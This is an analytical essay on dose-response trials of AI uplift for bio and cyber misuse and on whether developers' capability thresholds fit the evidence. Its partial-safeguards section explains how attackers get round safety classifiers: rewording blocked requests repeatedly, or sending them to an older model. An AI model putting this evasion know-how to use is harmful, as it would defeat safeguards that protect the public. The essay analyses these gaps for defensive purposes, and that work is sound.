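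The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) allows any single continuous measurement to serve as the dose, as long as analysts can order its values and interpret the differences between them. A ranking of AI models doesn't qualify, because it orders the models without showing how far apart they are.

A few findings don't depend on the scale. A dip below the baseline remains a dip, and a range of doses with no gain remains flat. Researchers can also leave the dose out and plot one response against another, such as end-to-end success against average per-step success. This would test whether small gains at each step add up to a sudden gain in end-to-end success, without requiring a measure of how strong the models are.

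### Choosing a unit

A trial could measure the dose of AI help by the number of steps it covers, allowing help with none, three, six or nine steps of a ten-step task. Because some steps matter more than others, the researchers would have to choose at random which steps each person gets help with. Otherwise, a jump in performance between three steps and six might only mean that the bottleneck was among the added three.

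Researchers could also measure a model's help in equivalent hours of expert coaching. They could give groups of novices 0, 2, 8 or 32 hours with a human expert, and find out which group does as well as novices with a given model. They would have to make this match on a different task from the one they want to study. If they used the same task, each model's result would lie on the coaching curve by definition, and the curve's shape would show only how coaching affects performance.

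Tokens are easy to count, but the shape of the curve still depends on the scale used to plot them. In AISI's cyber tests, success rose in a straight line when plotted against doublings of the token limit, but flattened when plotted against the number of tokens. The number of tokens is the better scale for estimating what an attack would cost, because attackers pay for tokens. Doublings are better for forecasting if attackers' budgets grow by a constant factor each year.

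The choice of dose measure can change whether a trend is statistically significant. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, a statistically significant trend. In the same data, it fell by about 6% for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

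### Assigning doses at random

Once they have a unit of dose, the researchers should randomly assign people to at least four doses, including no AI. The European Medicines Agency considers three doses enough to test whether a drug has an effect, but requires four to model the curve. The modeling method's developers recommend four to seven doses besides the placebo, with the largest more than ten times the smallest.

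Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial decided for themselves how much to use AI. Randomly assigning the dose removes this self-selection, but only if analysts compare people by the dose they were assigned. Some people with a large allowance will use little of it, and moving them to a lower-dose group would bring the self-selection back.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people respond to AI that acts like a friend. By adjusting a model's internal activations, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They first had 297 people rate the versions, to check that equal adjustments produced equal changes in behaviour. Then they assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks. The moderately warm versions were the most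 appealing and produced the most attachment, a peak that a trial of only the two extremes would have missed. Uplift researchers could also calibrate the dose in a separate study, though warmth is not the same as help with a task.

Merali's trial also shows why a trial should measure more than one outcome. On analysis and writing tasks, the quality of the work models produced alone rose by half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in training compute. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Even the weakest models gave users the full gain in quality, but stronger models saved them more time. The best models scored 6 or more alone, so their users were making the work worse.

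### A human coach, and more than one level of skill

One group of novices should get a human expert as a coach instead of AI. If coached novices succeed 80% of the time and novices with the best model 25%, better AI help could still raise success a great deal. If coached novices also reach only 25%, the task itself or the time limit is probably holding everyone back, and a flat curve at the top would say little about the models. The coach should give advice without doing any of the work. (A coach's success rate is not a strict upper limit, since a future model might know more than the coach and would never be unavailable.)

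The coached group would also give forecasters some evidence about models stronger than any that exist, because good coaching can stand in for such a model. The developers of the drug-trial method advise against using a fitted curve to predict effects outside the range of doses tested. In AI safety, people usually worry most about the next model, which lies outside that range.

Researchers can't assign skill at random, but they can recruit both novices and trained people and randomly assign the dose within each group. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a trial with 300 translators in which the gains from better models were four times larger for the less skilled, a difference that an average over all the translators would have hidden.

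A factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors, makes good use of participants. Kirk and colleagues crossed their five doses with two kinds of conversation topic and with whether the model could remember earlier chats. Each of the 20 combinations had only about 100 people, but every participant counted towards the comparisons of dose, topic and memory.

### Supplying the right answer at one step

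To find the bottleneck, researchers can give some participants a correct answer or a finished intermediate product at one randomly chosen step, then see how much further they get. Engineers already use this method on software. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes paying people to simulate repairs to an image-captioning system, one component at a time, to find which repair would most improve the captions. All the repairs and evaluations together cost $1,850.

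*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports a similar test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison as a separate task, but no agent got it right when it had to carry out the whole analysis. The researchers then inserted correct inputs at two points in the agents' own pipelines to locate the failure.

In a long task, supplying a single step may change the final success rate too little to notice. In the earlier example, eight of the ten steps have a 70% success rate and two have a 30% rate, so end-to-end success is 0.5%. Supplying one of the easier steps raises it to 0.7%, and supplying one of the hard steps raises it to 1.7%. Telling those apart would take thousands of people. But if researchers supply every step except one, the success rate for the whole task equals the rate for the remaining step, which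 is 70% or 30%. Telling these apart would take only about 21 people per group.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing tasks into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that researchers see everyone attempt every part. But success rates measured this way can't simply be multiplied to get the success rate for the whole task, so researchers should also record how people do on a step when they reach it by completing the earlier ones.

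The reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial left open whether the right choice of fragments and method would have doubled the success rate in the cloning task. Researchers could also settle this by supplying this step, giving the right choices to a random half of the participants. About 108 people in each half would be enough to distinguish a 16% success rate from a 32% one.

The same method can test whether a bottleneck causes a threshold. If weak models add nothing because everyone gets stuck at one step, supplying that step should make the weak models start to help. If the curve stays flat after researchers supply each step in turn, either people are failing at several steps at once or weak models give no useful help.

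### Recording every step, and repeating the trial

A fixed deadline can make a proportional gain look like a threshold. Suppose a task takes 12 weeks without AI and each increase in the dose saves two weeks, so people need 12, 10, 8 or 6 weeks. In an eight-week trial, nobody with the two lowest doses finishes and everybody with the two highest doses does. Researchers should therefore record when each person starts and completes each step, and treat people who run out of time as unfinished rather than unable to do the task.

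The order of the tasks also matters. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could choose which task to work on, and tasks became available at different times. Hong and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate these effects from the effect of AI on individual tasks. A trial that measures the shape of the curve should fix the order of the tasks and the time available for each.

Finally, researchers should repeat the same tasks with each generation of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises fixing the model version for the length of a trial. Each repeat should include a group that uses a model from the previous round. If this group does better than the people who used that model last time, either people have become more skilled at using AI or the new participants are more able. Researchers can then separate this gain from improvement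 in the models. They should keep the tasks secret, or later models may learn the answers in training.

### What each kind of response predicts

The table applies when the researchers have chosen a unit and spaced the doses evenly. The threshold column describes a threshold that lies within the tested range and comes from a bottleneck.

| Part of the design | Proportional response | Response threshold | Saturating response |
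|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more doses | Each added dose brings about the same gain | Low doses match the baseline, then success rises steeply | The first dose brings most of the gain |
| Human coach | Coached novices do better than any AI group, and the AI groups approach them evenly | Coached novices do far better than the low-dose groups | All AI groups do about equally well, at or below the coached rate |
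| Dose crossed with skill | Steady gains at each level of skill | Trained people start to gain at a lower dose than novices | Novices gain most from the first dose, and trained people gain little |
| One step supplied | A modest extra gain at every dose | Supplying one particular step makes low doses start to work | Supplying a step that AI can't help with raises the level at which success flattens |
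| Record of steps and times | More people pass every step at each higher dose | More people reach the same step and get stuck, until a higher dose gets them past it | Early steps improve at the first dose, and later doses change little |
| Next generation of models | About the same gain per unit of dose as before | A gain much larger than earlier ones | A smaller gain than before |
| Result that would refute it | A middle dose clearly off the line between no AI and the top dose | A clear gain at a dose well below the supposed threshold | A larger gain from the last added dose than from the first |

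Anyone who predicts a threshold must say where it is. Otherwise, if the gain rises steadily across all the doses, they can always reply that the threshold lies just above the highest one. The coached group and the supplied steps make that reply harder to defend, because they show what happens when people get better help than existing models can give.

### Fitting and comparing the curves

Analysts should fit at least three models to the results. The linear model has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A segmented model is flat at $R_0$ up to a dose $c$, then rises in a straight line:

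$$R = R_0 \quad (D \le c), \qquad R = R_0 + b(D-c) \quad (D > c)$$

The Hill equation has four parameters and can produce either a gentle curve or a steep one. A model with more parameters can nearly always fit at least as well as one with fewer, so analysts add a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to the measure of misfit for every parameter, and analysts choose the model with the lowest total.

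Suppose that 137 people receive each of four doses, numbered 0 to 3, and that 7, 8, 10 and 34 of them succeed, or 5%, 6%, 7% and 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Misfit | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Segmented | 3 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Hill | 4 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

The straight line is clearly the worst of the three models. But the segmented model ranks above the Hill equation only because it has one fewer parameter, so we can't tell from these data whether there is a true threshold or just a steep curve. We also can't tell exactly where the rise begins, because a break anywhere between doses 2 and 3 would fit nearly as well. Testing more doses in that range would help with both questions, but a larger group at dose 0 would not.

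Drug researchers already have a procedure for this kind of uncertainty, called MCP-Mod ("multiple comparison procedure – modelling"). *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) reports that both the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration have approved it. Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues extended it to yes-or-no outcomes, such as completing a task, in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013).

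1. Before the trial, the researchers list the shapes they consider plausible and guess the parameters of each.
2. For each shape, they work out a weighted sum of the groups' results that is good at detecting it. With four equal groups, simple weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3 for a straight line, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for a jump at the top dose.
3. After the trial, they test whether any of these sums is larger than chance would explain, with a correction for having tested several shapes.
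4. If so, they fit the shapes that passed, then choose the best by AIC or a similar measure, or average them.

In the invented results, the sum for a straight line is 4.7 standard errors above zero and the sum for a jump is 4.8. Both shapes would easily pass the test, even though the bend has a much better AIC than the line. Passing the test for a shape is therefore good evidence that AI help has some effect, but weak evidence that the curve has that shape. The European Medicines Agency similarly warns that a sample large enough to detect a response is usually unsuitable for estimating the curve.

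The researchers also have to guess well before they see the data. Pinheiro and colleagues say that changing the guesses afterward would seriously increase false positives. Burnett et al. (2020) add in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* that the test can lose much of its power if the true curve resembles none of the listed shapes. An uplift trial should therefore include a curve that dips before it rises, in case weak AI models mislead people. *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Dose-Response Effect using Multiple Nonlinear Regression Models* (2015) describes an alternative test that allows a range of parameter values for each regression model, so the result depends less on a single guess.

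### How many people would it take?

To compare success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 people per group. Distinguishing a proportional gain from a threshold can be easier if the top dose has a large effect. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% succeed with the top dose. A straight line then predicts 15% at the middle dose, while a threshold above the middle dose predicts 5%.

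| True rate at the middle dose | What the trial has to show | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | The middle dose is above the 5% baseline, so there is no threshold above it | 137 |
| 5% | The middle dose is below the straight line, so the response is not proportional | 84 |
| 10% | The middle dose is above the baseline | 430 |
| 10% | The middle dose is below the straight line | 470 |

A trial with 137 people per group can tell a straight line from a sharp threshold, but it will often miss a gentle upward curve that lies between the two. To support a threshold, researchers must show that the result at the middle dose fell below the straight line. Finding that the middle dose was "not significantly better" than no AI is not enough.

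Four groups of 137 people total 548, about three and a half times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which would raise the size of each group to about 233.

Differences in gain between skill groups require the largest samples to detect. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and trained people's from 40% to 60%. Showing that trained people gain ten percentage points more takes about 514 people in each of four groups (novices and trained people, with and without AI), or more than 2,000 altogether. A first trial could include both skill groups to see whether their curves look very different, but its designers shouldn't promise to measure a modest difference.

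If none of $n$ people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is 5%. This upper bound is 10% for 30 people and 1% for 300.

The Los Alamos researchers reject this kind of calculation for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary so much. They suggest a group size of about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they consider enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of including no such event. They also advise recording mistakes in detail, which is useful but doesn't replace choosing a sample size to suit the question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly asks that reports make clear what a study had enough power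 to show and what it did not.

These calculations also depend on guessing the baseline correctly, which Hong and colleagues did not do in their plan. Researchers could check their guess with an inexpensive pilot of several dozen people working without AI before they fix the size of the main trial.

### What red-teaming can add

Red-teaming can't provide the success rates needed to plot a dose-response curve. Red-teamers are usually skilled, choose their own methods and try again until something works, so we can't infer from their results how many ordinary users would succeed. Even if a team completes a task on its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5%.

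Expert testing can still make a trial much better. In the time it takes to recruit participants, a few experts can try a dozen models and note the step where each attempt fails. If the five weakest models all fail at the same step and the sixth gets past it, the researchers know which step to supply and which models to use as doses. Otherwise they might space the doses evenly and have only one or two near the possible threshold.

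Red-teaming also shows what the strongest users can get from a model. Researchers could give two groups of participants the same model and teach only one group the red team's most successful methods. If only the trained group does well, poor elicitation is keeping the curve for ordinary users flat. A red team's failure is less informative, since a different team might have succeeded.

### Cost, ethics and who could run the trials

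Cyber security is the cheapest place to start. AISI put the cost of a long attempt at its simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Running 137 attempts at each of four token limits would therefore cost at most about $47,000. This experiment would measure how a model's own success rate changes with its token budget, but not how much the model helps a person.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At the same cost per person, a trial of 548 people would cost $6.8 million, but the actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The expert coaches would be an extra expense, and they might be the hardest part of the trial to arrange.

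Fast progress in AI is less of a problem for this kind of trial than for one that tests whether the newest model is safe, because a two-year-old model can still serve as a low dose. Developers change and withdraw the models they host, though, so a model that researchers can download and keep is better. Kirk and colleagues used one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1, which also let them adjust the dose inside the model. For the top dose, Righetti, writing for METR, mentions a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting new participants as new models appear. If the tasks and rules stayed the same, each new model would add a point to the same curve.

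The ethical problems are harder. The Los Alamos researchers say that a practice task must be harmless even if participants make mistakes, so using safe materials is not enough if someone could combine them into something hazardous. Coaching is also a concern because the trial would teach hundreds of people skills with some dangerous uses. Screening participants and choosing tasks already common in university courses would reduce this risk, but also make the participants and tasks less like the real ones.

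Publication is also a risk, because identifying the bottleneck in a dangerous task shows attackers where to look for help. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial and authorized publication, although two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. Researchers who run a trial that supplies steps one at a time could publish the shape of the curve, the group sizes and the doses, and name the critical step only to governments and developers. Outsiders could not then check everything themselves, but an independent reviewer with access to the full data could confirm the results. The guidelines for AI trials already recommend such a review for other reasons.

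Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. The Los Alamos researchers propose a consortium that runs one or more large experiments and turns the results into tests that are cheap to repeat. Companies have the models, including versions without safeguards, but they have an interest in the outcome. A government institute seems better placed to lead, because it can keep sensitive results secret and compare models from competing developers. AISI already has much of the experience. Its staff worked with the University of Oxford on the five-dose trial of friendly AI, and it runs its own cyber ranges. It would still need a partner for the laboratory work, and Active Site, which ran the trial of 153 novices, is the obvious candidate.

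## How do developers set their decision thresholds, and do these fit the evidence?

Developers set their decision thresholds mostly by judgement. They define these thresholds with words such as "significant" or "meaningful" and rarely say how much uplift would count. Nobody has yet run an experiment that could locate a response threshold, so developers don't know of a jump in risk where they could place a decision threshold.

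### The levels in force

Anthropic's two levels in the table, CB-1 and CB-2, come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Their wording in the table dates from May 2025 and comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

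| Level | Who gets help | To do what | How much help counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
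| OpenAI High (biology and chemistry) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical (biology and chemistry) | An expert, or no one | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model and its equipment complete the whole production cycle | Enables the expert, or works without one | Not stated |
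| OpenAI High (cyber) | Any user | Attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or find and exploit useful flaws | Automates the work and so removes a bottleneck | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical (cyber) | Any user | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Needs no human help beyond, at most, a goal | Not stated |
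| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause mass casualties | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | Not stated |

The Frontier Model Forum finds that six companies share one core threshold for biology, which it calls "non-expert uplift". It also concedes that, because the definitions use words like "significant", each developer must decide how much uplift is too much. An outsider can't tell from these definitions whether a rise in novices' success rate from 1% to 2% would count. Amazon's version requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. On a task with many steps, novices would start to get significant help long before they reached that level.

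The Anthropic and OpenAI levels also miss models that help trained people make known weapons but are no use to novices. The lower levels cover novices and known weapons, while the upper levels mostly cover experts and new weapons. Microsoft's medium level does cover this case. The gap matters because trained people may benefit first. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

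### How near Claude Opus 4 came to a numerical bar

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is one of the few documents that give numerical thresholds. Anthropic varied the amount of uplift in a model of overall risk and estimated that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. In a trial that scored written plans for acquiring a weapon, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

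The Opus 4 group scored 63%, seven points below the lower threshold of 70%, which is 2.8 times the control group's score of 25%. This gap is smaller than the margins of 11 to 13 points that Anthropic reported on each average.

The upper bar had a worse problem, because it was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. Unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous. The trial could have shown that the risk was acceptable or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the risk was high.

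A risk model also needs the probability of a completed attack, and marks for plans that still contain critical errors can't supply it.

### Acting because a level can't be ruled out

Anthropic considered the result acceptable by itself, but after weighing all the evidence, it decided it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Under this rule, the developer applies the stricter safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

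Nine months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported the laboratory trial of 153 novices to get better evidence, and found the results ambiguous too, partly because stronger models had come out before the trial ended. With later models, the company has moved closer to concluding that the threshold has been crossed. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*.

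OpenAI has a more formal procedure. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It can add "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the results. OpenAI treats a model's best test performance as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more from it.

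The same rule worked faster in a cyber case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. By 1 September, after more tests, the company believed that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The doubt lasted less than four weeks, probably because cyber tests are much quicker to repeat than laboratory trials.

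Applying safeguards whenever a capability level can't be ruled out makes the test for that level less useful over time. A developer that can't rule out the level for one model will rarely be able to rule it out for a stronger one. The safeguards then stay in place and the test no longer distinguishes between models, so later decisions about safeguards depend on the threshold for the next level up.

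### How the latest system cards decide

For Anthropic, that is CB-2. The company judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from its system card, an exercise in which teams of participants worked with the model on two research scenarios:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
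- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No submission, with this model or an earlier one, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the question.

These measures would give different curves, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low. If teams need both speed and a feasible design, low feasibility still limits them, and faster work adds little for now. That is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's decision, and thezvi agrees with it. But he complains that the company never said what result would have led to the opposite decision. He expects a later model to bring a sudden change and doubts that this method will detect it in advance.

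Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. In the 2025 version of its policy, the upper level concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. Since May 2026, it has concerned a team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. The new wording is more specific, and Anthropic says it better matches the threat the company worries about. But anyone comparing judgements across models now has to check which definition each judgement used.

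### If the response is proportional

A single trigger is a poor fit for a proportional dose-response relationship, because risk starts to grow long before the trigger and keeps growing after it. Suppose a developer acts only when AI raises science graduates' laboratory success rate to 11%. In Righetti's risk model, the yearly chance of an epidemic would already have risen from 0.15% to about 0.44% when the success rate reached 10%.

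Several levels, each with its own safeguards, would fit the evidence better. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* took a similar approach, grading each risk as low, medium, high or critical so that the company could "apply more tailored mitigations". In 2024, OpenAI raised its weapons rating from low to medium for o1-preview, which gave trained experts more help with planning than a search engine did. This early sign of uplift would not have met the novice threshold.

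OpenAI says it dropped the two lower grades from the 2025 version because they played no part in how it carried out the policy. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that they had little practical function but describes their removal as a loss, since the scale helped outsiders think about how dangerous a model was. Both points seem right. A grade that requires no action doesn't reduce risk, but it does record an increase in risk before the risk is high.

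### If there is a response threshold

A trigger suits a response threshold much better, provided the developer sets the trigger far enough below the steep part of the curve. The gap must allow for errors in the developer's tests and for how much models improve before the next test.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tried to set a numerical safety margin. Its tests had to give warning while models were still at one-sixth of the dangerous scale, measured as training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned a new round of tests at every fourfold increase in scale, so that the next round would come before models reached the dangerous level.

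In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it had no technique for predicting one confidently. It then dropped the number. The admission remains on the policy's history page, where Anthropic (2026) argues that the lapse posed little risk because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale". This argument is sound if the response is proportional, but weaker for a task with many steps, because end-to-end success can jump while the capabilities behind it improve smoothly.

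The steep Hill curve ($h=4$) shows how hard it is to make such a margin work. Suppose scale is the dose and the dangerous level is $EC_{50}$, where AI produces half of the maximum possible increase in success.

| Scale as a share of $EC_{50}$ | Share of the maximum increase |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.08% |
| 2/3 (the next test, at four times the scale) | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |

A trial at the first of these scales would record no extra completions, so counting completed tasks would give a developer no warning at the one point where the policy required it. For early warning, developers need measures that change sooner, such as the number of steps people complete or the number of critical errors in each plan. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy for developers, provides early warning by setting "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

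Anthropic's current timetable calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The second rule matters more, because a margin of a few months may offer no protection if a single release can bring a large jump in capability. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. Anthropic is also less sure than it was in 2024 that change will be smooth. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its case on misaligned AI.

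### Why keep triggers at all?

Even if risk rises evenly, a threshold lets a developer commit to safeguards before it has a finished product and customers waiting. If a developer promised only to keep safeguards "in proportion to risk", outsiders could not tell when it had broken that promise. Anthropic says its thresholds forced it to build better classifiers in time, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

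Checking whether a threshold fits the evidence also requires the threshold to be fixed, and most of these policies don't fix one. OpenAI's indicative thresholds come closest, though its advisory group can still decide based on all the evidence. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will be decisive. It now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that its model is safe, and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as strong.

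Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. By its own account, this failed because a company that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold can't make a strong case to others. Such a rule works well as a precaution within one company but gives outsiders poor evidence.

### Comparing with the past or with the market

The baseline a model is compared against can matter as much as the threshold itself. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the right quantity to measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing technology, such as web search and models already available. They wrote about models that anyone can download, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk. Their argument is strong for decisions about a single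 release, because if people can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm and loses the benefits.

Small increases in uplift accumulate across releases. If each release multiplies novices' success rate by 1.2, ten releases multiply it by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. A developer whose threshold is a fivefold increase would cross it at the ninth release if it compared each model with a baseline from a fixed year, but would never cross it if it compared each model with the previous one.

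Small gains between releases are also hard to detect because they require large trials. If 5% of novices succeed with the previous model and 6% with the new one, showing the difference would take about 8,100 people per group, by the formula for comparing two success rates. If the tenth model raises success to 31%, showing an increase from the original 5% would take about 30 people per group. Trials of any realistic size that compared each release only with the one before it would find no significant difference all ten times.

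A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost" but may become too inflexible as the world changes.

A fixed-year baseline measures how much more dangerous the world has become with AI, which governments need to know, while a current-market baseline measures how much one company's decision would change that danger. Developers could report both. Reporting only the second loses less information if there is a response threshold, because the release that crosses it will stand out even against its predecessor, whereas no release will stand out if the response is proportional.

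OpenAI and Anthropic both allow marginal arguments. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others already offer. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the decision. These conditions require a company to state the total risk, but that total can still rise if every company can cite the others' models to justify its own.

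### What the shapes imply for partial safeguards

No safeguard blocks all dangerous help. A partial safeguard's effect depends on the shape of the dose-response curve and on which part of the help it blocks.

First suppose that safeguards weaken the model's help evenly across the task. The table starts with a model whose help is four times the $EC_{50}$ on the steep Hill curve.

| Share of the help that gets through | Uplift left, proportional response | Uplift left, steep curve |
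|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 50% | 94% |
| A quarter | 25% | 50% |
| An eighth | 13% | 6% |

With a proportional response, each bit of help blocked removes the same amount of uplift, so even a safeguard that blocks only some of the help is worth having. On the steep curve, blocking the first half of the help removes almost no uplift, because what remains is still well above the threshold. Nearly all the reduction comes from blocking the rest. The same safeguard could therefore be very effective when models have only just crossed the threshold and nearly useless two generations later.

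Blocking AI help with particular steps works better than weakening it generally, which leaves the attacker with some help at every step. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success without AI and 90% with it. AI then raises the chance of completing the whole task from 0.1% to 35%. If safeguards remove all help with five of the steps, that chance falls to 1.8%. The blocked steps are bottlenecks, so even a better model that gave perfect help with the other five would raise it only to 3%.

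This depends on what people get in place of the blocked answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks a biology request, the older Claude Opus 5 answers it. If the older model's answers gave an 80% success rate at each of the five blocked steps, end-to-end success would be 19% instead of 1.8%. The older model's safeguards might also block the request, and so might another company's, but an attacker needs only one source of help for each step. If a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests at random, someone who rewords a request ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

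The number of blocked requests reveals little about how much a model helps attackers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then made about 40% fewer biology blocks than the version before it. Attackers gained nothing if all the newly allowed requests were harmless, but they may have gained a great deal if a few concerned a bottleneck. Only a test of end-to-end success with the safeguards switched on could show which happened.

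Safeguards can also leave some users uncovered. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its bioweapon classifiers. Any contractor with bad intentions would have had the model's unfiltered help, so the shape of the dose-response curve is no reassurance in this case, and the added risk depends on how many such contractors there were. For CB-1, which mainly concerns large numbers of novices, a gap limited to contractors probably adds little risk. It could matter much more for CB-2, because one capable team would be enough.
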